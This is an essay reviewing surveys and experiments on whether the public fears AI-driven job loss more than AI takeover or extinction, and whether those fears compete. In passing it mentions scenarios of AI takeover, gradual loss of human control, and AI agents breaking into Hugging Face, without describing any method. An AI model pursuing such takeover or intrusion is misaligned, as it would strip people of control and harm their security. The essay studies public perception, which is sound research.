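Some critics have argued that extinction from AI should not be a priority even for governments. The essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that global priorities must be urgent as well as important. It added that if the signatories of the 2023 statement thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. That was a fair challenge, since the statement gave no date. By late 2026 Coxon and Christiano had given dates within a few years, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development, though not for closing their data centres. The disagreement about urgency is now mostly about whether those dates are plausible.

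### Job loss as an early stage of something larger

The two fears may also overlap. If humans lose control of AI gradually, losing work to it would be an early part of that process, so a person who fears job loss may already fear a larger risk without calling it that.

Ordinary people have influence partly because others need their work. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, the studios had to negotiate because they couldn't make new shows without scripts. If an AI system could write the scripts, the studios could wait indefinitely. Nurses, civil servants and soldiers could lose their bargaining power in the same way. A government that no longer depended on its people's labour or on taxes on their wages would have less reason to listen to them. They might find it hard to win back their influence by voting if AI systems also ran the administration and supplied most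 of the news.

People could also lose the ability to make decisions for themselves. In a 2023 Scientific American essay, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston dismisses extinction scenarios as science fiction but worries about this slower decline. As people hand decisions about hiring and lending to software, they get less practice and become worse at making them. The researcher expects humanity to survive, but "impoverished". Someone can therefore reject extinction scenarios and still expect people to lose much of their control over their lives.

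If this is right, widespread job loss is worse than it looks. Suppose it had a 1% chance of leading to a permanent loss of human influence, with a harm of 100. That would add 1 to job loss's original harm of 1, doubling the total. The break-even chance of a separate, sudden catastrophe would also double, to 0.2% a year.

There are good reasons to doubt that the first stage leads to the last. Machines replaced most farm labour in rich countries, and the people who left the land found other work and kept the vote. AI might differ because it could do the new jobs too, but nobody has shown that it will. The illustrator may also be thinking about her rent rather than the balance of power between people and machines.

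Job loss isn't connected to every larger risk. The AI takeover within three years that Christiano describes could happen while most people still had jobs, and so could an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Retraining and payments to artists wouldn't help prevent either. A person who worries only about work may be right that a gradual loss of influence would start there, but still be unprepared for a sudden one.

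## Whether people doubt the larger risks or neglect them, and whether the two fears compete

An illustrator could be unprepared for an AI takeover because she doubts that one will happen, or because she expects one and still gives it little thought. A poll that measures only how worried she is can't distinguish doubt from neglect. A good argument might change a doubter's priorities, but someone who already accepts the danger needs some other reason to pay attention to it.

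Another open question is whether fear of losing work displaces worry about larger AI risks or increases it. A story about layoffs could make an AI takeover seem less pressing, or it could make people more afraid of both.

The explanations for fearing job disruption more make different predictions on both points.

| Explanation | Doubt or neglect? | What news of job losses should do to fear of a takeover |
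|---|---|---|
| Delay | Neglect, because people accept the risk but give it less weight | Very little, unless it makes a takeover seem closer |
| Vividness | Doubt if people judge likelihood by examples, neglect if vividness affects only their feelings | Reduce it, by drawing attention to something easier to picture |
| Misjudged growth | Doubt that it could happen soon | Increase it, if people realize how fast AI is improving |
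| Avoiding thoughts of death | Neglect, even by people who find the danger believable | Reduce it, by offering a less frightening AI problem to think about |
| The ordering is reasonable | Doubt | Increase it only as far as the losses are evidence of what AI can do |

### How likely and how severe people think each risk is

Americans surveyed by Hoes and Gilardi rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms over the same ten years, but about equal in impact. The difference in likelihood looks more like doubt than neglect, because someone who discounts distant harms would care less about a catastrophe in 2034 but would have no reason to call it less probable. The ratings come from the last of three experiments, run in February, May and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, all in the US except for 1,500 Britons.

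People's answers could still have depended on when they expected a catastrophe. Someone certain of an AI takeover in 2050 would also have called it unlikely within ten years. The ratings show that people doubted a catastrophe would come soon, but some may have expected one later.

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked about a longer period, "the next decade or two". In October 2023 they surveyed 396 registered US voters about 18 risks from advanced AI. One was economic disruption that would make skills obsolete and put many people out of work. Three were existential: an AI government that most of humanity would reject, the collapse of civilization, and human extinction. Voters thought these three were much less likely than the other risks but more severe.

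The two studies may disagree about severity because they used different scales. The voter study's scale ran from "negligible" to "catastrophic", which could lead people to reserve the top rating for extinction, whereas Hoes and Gilardi asked how "significant" the impact would be. People in neither study thought a catastrophe would be milder than the more ordinary harms, so low perceived severity can't explain why they fear job loss more.

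Voters rated the existential risks as more likely than 118 machine-learning researchers did in the same survey, so they were not unusually sceptical. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the voters were too alarmed or the researchers too complacent. Both samples were also weak. The team emailed 8,000 researchers to get 118 responses, and after weighting, the voters' answers were about as informative as those of 140 people chosen at random.

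Both studies predate the events of 2026, but newer polls still show that far more people expect AI to cause widespread job losses than human extinction. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 people in which only 11% disagreed that this would happen within ten years. At about the same time, 27% of voters told The Argument that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

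The real gap may be even wider than 41 points, because the extinction question had no deadline, which should have made it easier to say yes. But Verasight asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Doubt may also have weakened since then, because in September most Americans told Politico's pollster that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. However, people can more easily accept a "moderate risk" of something than call it likely. No poll since 2024 appears to have asked people to rate job loss and extinction on the same scale over the same period.

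### Whether an argument can reduce doubt

If people doubt the larger risks because they have never heard a good case for them, hearing one should change their estimates. The Harvard event in March 2026 was a small test of this. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then led a 35-minute conversation and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing may understand human values better. The audience answered the same questions before and after.

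*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the effect look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. We would expect this pattern if some doubt comes from unfamiliarity, though with groups this small, a few people could have changed it.

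The audience's median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023, although the Harvard question was conditional on companies developing AI largely unimpeded. All but one of the 89 had heard at least a little about the topic. People who can't bear to think about death presumably wouldn't attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, so the event can't show how they would react.

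The study has other limitations. Soares was both the speaker and one of its two authors. It had no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left because they were unconvinced, the reported average shift is too high. The survey also didn't ask about jobs.

### Voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher

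The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters gives the clearest sign of neglect. According to Jain, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, while 27% thought it likely to cause extinction. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

These figures imply that roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two issues (about 2% of all voters), compared with between 5% and 6% of other voters. Because the published percentages are rounded, the real shares could be equal. Thinking that AI would probably end humanity therefore made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a top issue.

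That is hard to reconcile with the view that people order their fears reasonably. Someone who thinks extinction is likely should put AI near the top of the list on any comparison of expected harm. The view still fits most of the other 73%, who may doubt the risk.

The article's headline overstates the result by saying that these voters "don't care". Each voter could choose only two issues, and AI may have come third. A woman who can't pay her rent and has a sick child would sensibly choose housing and health care, whatever she thinks of AI. But AI also did badly on a longer list. Gizmodo reports a poll in which it came 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance faster than the others.

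Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. They point out that voters oppose bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion. Ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the US, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis will make AI a priority.

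This is the vividness view applied to politics, and the finding about automation supports it for jobs. It is less clear whether a frightening incident would have the same effect on how people see the larger risks. AI agents broke into Hugging Face the month after the poll, so asking the same two questions again would help test this.

Some voters may not name AI as an issue because they think it will destroy humanity and no politician can stop it, rather than because they neglect the risk. However, by the autumn most Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, which suggests they thought somebody could. But supporting a policy in a poll is easy, and people can want a slowdown without expecting one.

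Others may expect extinction only in the distant future. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, for every five people who thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, only about two thought it that likely within ten. If that ratio held in 2026, about 11% of The Argument's voters expected extinction within ten years, which is still more than five times the 2% who expected it at some point and put AI in their top two. A distant date could therefore explain more than half of the 25%, but probably not all.

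People may also have answered without much conviction. In one YouGov poll, most Americans said an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but few seem to live as if they expect it. One way to check is to ask people the same question twice, since someone who makes up an answer on the spot may give a different one next time.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,241 American adults the same questions twice, about four months apart. Their two answers about whether AI would be good or bad for the country had a correlation of 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlation was almost the same, at 0.66, for a question about their own behaviour, how often they had used AI in the past month. So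 people's general opinions of AI are reasonably firm. The questions didn't cover extinction, though, and many people have had less reason to form an opinion on that.

A pollster could separate these possibilities by interviewing the same voters again. The pollster would ask those who had said extinction was likely to give a percentage and a date, and to say whether they thought the government could prevent it. A month later, the pollster would remind a random half of them of their answers and ask all of them to rank the issues again. The reminder would contain no new information about AI, so if it moved AI up the list, these voters had been neglecting a danger they believed in. If it made no difference even to people who gave a high percentage and an early date, helplessness or weak conviction would be more likely.

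The voters who called extinction unlikely need a different test, in which a random half of them would read the best available case for the risk. If those readers then thought extinction more likely and ranked AI higher among their concerns, doubt had been keeping AI low on their list. If they thought extinction more likely but didn't rank AI any higher, they would have joined the 25%.

### A finite pool of worry

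Long before AI became a common worry, psychologists studied how worries compete. Weber, who studied how people react to rare events, proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when one concern grows, others shrink. If so, an illustrator worried about next month's commissions would worry less about an AI takeover.

Grist (2010) describes an early study that asked farmers in Argentina how much they worried about political, economic and climate risks, then showed them a climate forecast. Greater worry about the climate went with less worry about politics, according to *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, a review by Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025). They also cite British and American studies in which concern about climate change seemed to fall during economic crises.

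Rankings of issues can't show that worry is finite, because they limit how many issues each person can name. For example, when unemployment rose in a Californian county, fewer residents named the environment as the most important policy issue. Each resident could name only one, so any increase in people choosing unemployment would reduce the number choosing other issues, even if nobody had become less worried about the environment. The same limit applies to AI's place among voters' top two issues.

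The coronavirus pandemic was a better test, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people took climate change just as seriously as before. The fourth, the perceived threat to themselves and their families, fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Three months into lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world, and 33% chose the virus. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" had fallen by more than half.

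*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the US, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The team, which included Weber, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

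It is odd that attention could fall so far without reducing worry. CU Boulder (2020) reports experiments by the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening, while risks they weren't attending to seemed less dangerous.

These results are consistent if asking about a risk draws people's attention to it. Someone who hasn't thought about the climate for weeks may report the worry she feels when a pollster brings it up. Polls on AI may have the same problem. Many Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about human survival, and they may have been sincere but hardly thought about it since. To find out, researchers could message people at random times of day and ask what they had been worrying about, without mentioning AI.

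Competition between worries may also run mainly in one direction. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, analysed surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 using equations that ecologists developed for predators and prey, in which each worry can raise or lower the others. Growing concern about the economy often lowered concern about the environment, but growing concern about the environment often raised concern about the economy. Sotis suggests a pyramid of worries, with basic ones such as the economy at the bottom and the environment at the top.

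If fears about AI work in the same way, worrying about jobs would make people less worried about an AI takeover, but warning them about a takeover wouldn't reduce their worry about jobs. This is only an analogy, since nobody has fitted the model to fears about AI.

Evidence from Ukraine suggests instead that the two fears don't compete. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed an autumn 2023 survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those the war had affected least. If a war doesn't reduce people's worry about climate change, a shortage of commissions probably doesn't reduce their worry about larger AI risks. But the survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war made anyone more worried, and people inclined to worry may have given high answers to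 both questions.

Experiments on competing crises are also inconclusive. In one that Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite, mentioning the pandemic or Russian aggression made Europeans less supportive of climate policies. In another, the war in Ukraine didn't reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. Overall, the evidence that risks compete for attention and political priority is stronger than the evidence that they compete for worry.

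### What extinction headlines do to other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test critics' claim that extinction warnings distract people from the harms AI is already causing. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

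The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
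| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four tests of them would probably pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance.

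The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Of the seven results for immediate harms, only the fall in perceived impact in May was in the direction that critics feared. That fall is believable, because biased hiring software may look like a small problem to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, but the larger experiment in June found a slight rise instead. The evidence for increases is not much stronger, since only February's remained significant after the correction. The headlines probably had very little effect on people's views of immediate harms.

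This is good evidence against the distraction claim, but it doesn't directly test the finite pool of worry. Hoes and Gilardi asked people what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter, but not how worried they were. After reading about extinction, an illustrator might still rate job losses as very likely but worry about them less. The immediate harms in the study also included bias and misinformation, so the results aren't specific to jobs.

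The distraction hypothesis also covers only one direction. In Sotis's pyramid, the effect would run the other way, with worry about jobs pushing down worry about extinction. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and the experiments support that as advice to people who warn about extinction. They are much less reassuring to people who want the public to take extinction seriously and see that the news is full of layoffs.

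### Whether the two fears reinforce each other

The opposite claim is that fear of one AI risk makes people more open to others. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, written between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, Carlini (2025) places job loss and extinction on one spectrum of AI capability. Mass unemployment would require models quite a bit better than those of early 2025, and extinction would require even better ones. Someone who expects the first has already accepted much of the argument for the second. Carlini wants people who worry about either risk to work together instead of fighting.

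Carlini also writes that many reasonable researchers think the extinction argument sounds like science fiction, and then dismiss nearer risks along with it. This may well happen among researchers, but Hoes and Gilardi's headlines didn't make the public think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm.

People who expect AI to cause mass unemployment also tend to expect superintelligence beyond human control. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method to sort Swedish survey respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 47% of the sample, was optimistic about AI. Its members had a 21% chance of expecting mass unemployment and an 11% chance of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence. In a more worried group, 42% of the sample, those chances were 70% and 65%. Respondents who expected mass unemployment sooner also tended to expect uncontrollable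 superintelligence sooner, with a correlation of 0.51.

Similarly, American voters who thought in 2023 that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe such as the collapse of civilization also tended to think it likely to cause a global financial meltdown. The public mostly doesn't divide into people who care about present harms and people who care about extinction, though commentators may.

These correlations don't rule out competition, because they compare different people. Suppose an anxious illustrator rates her worry about jobs at 8 and about a takeover at 7, while a calm programmer rates his at 3 and 2. The illustrator then loses a client, and her ratings change to 9 and 6. A pollster would still find that the person who worries more about jobs also worries more about a takeover, even though the illustrator's fear about jobs has displaced some of her fear of a takeover. The rise in both worries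 in 2026 doesn't rule out competition either, because the same news could have increased both.

Whether the two fears compete matters to campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues propose using concern about jobs and children to make AI a political priority, which they hope will create demand for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That could work if people who become angry about layoffs go on to support limits on dangerous AI. But if worrying about jobs makes people worry less about a takeover, the campaign might win money for retraining and leave the larger risks as low on the agenda as before. Their message test can't show which would happen, because it measured how persuasive the messages were and did not measure worry.

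An experiment could test whether the two fears compete. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about job losses caused by AI, an AI system escaping human control, or something unrelated. They would then ask everyone how worried they were about both risks, once right away and again a few weeks later. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation. If the job stories reduced worry about AI escaping control, that would support the vividness view, or the idea that people prefer a less frightening problem. If the stories increased that worry, the researchers would also want to know whether readers now expected AI to improve faster, as the view that people misjudge growth predicts.

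Reading about someone else's layoff is a weak substitute for losing work, though. A longer study could follow several thousand programmers, writers and illustrators for a few years and compare the fears about AI of those who lost work to it with those of the people who didn't. An illustrator dropped by her publisher might stop thinking about an AI takeover because she is too busy looking for clients, or she might start to fear one after seeing how quickly AI became able to do her job.
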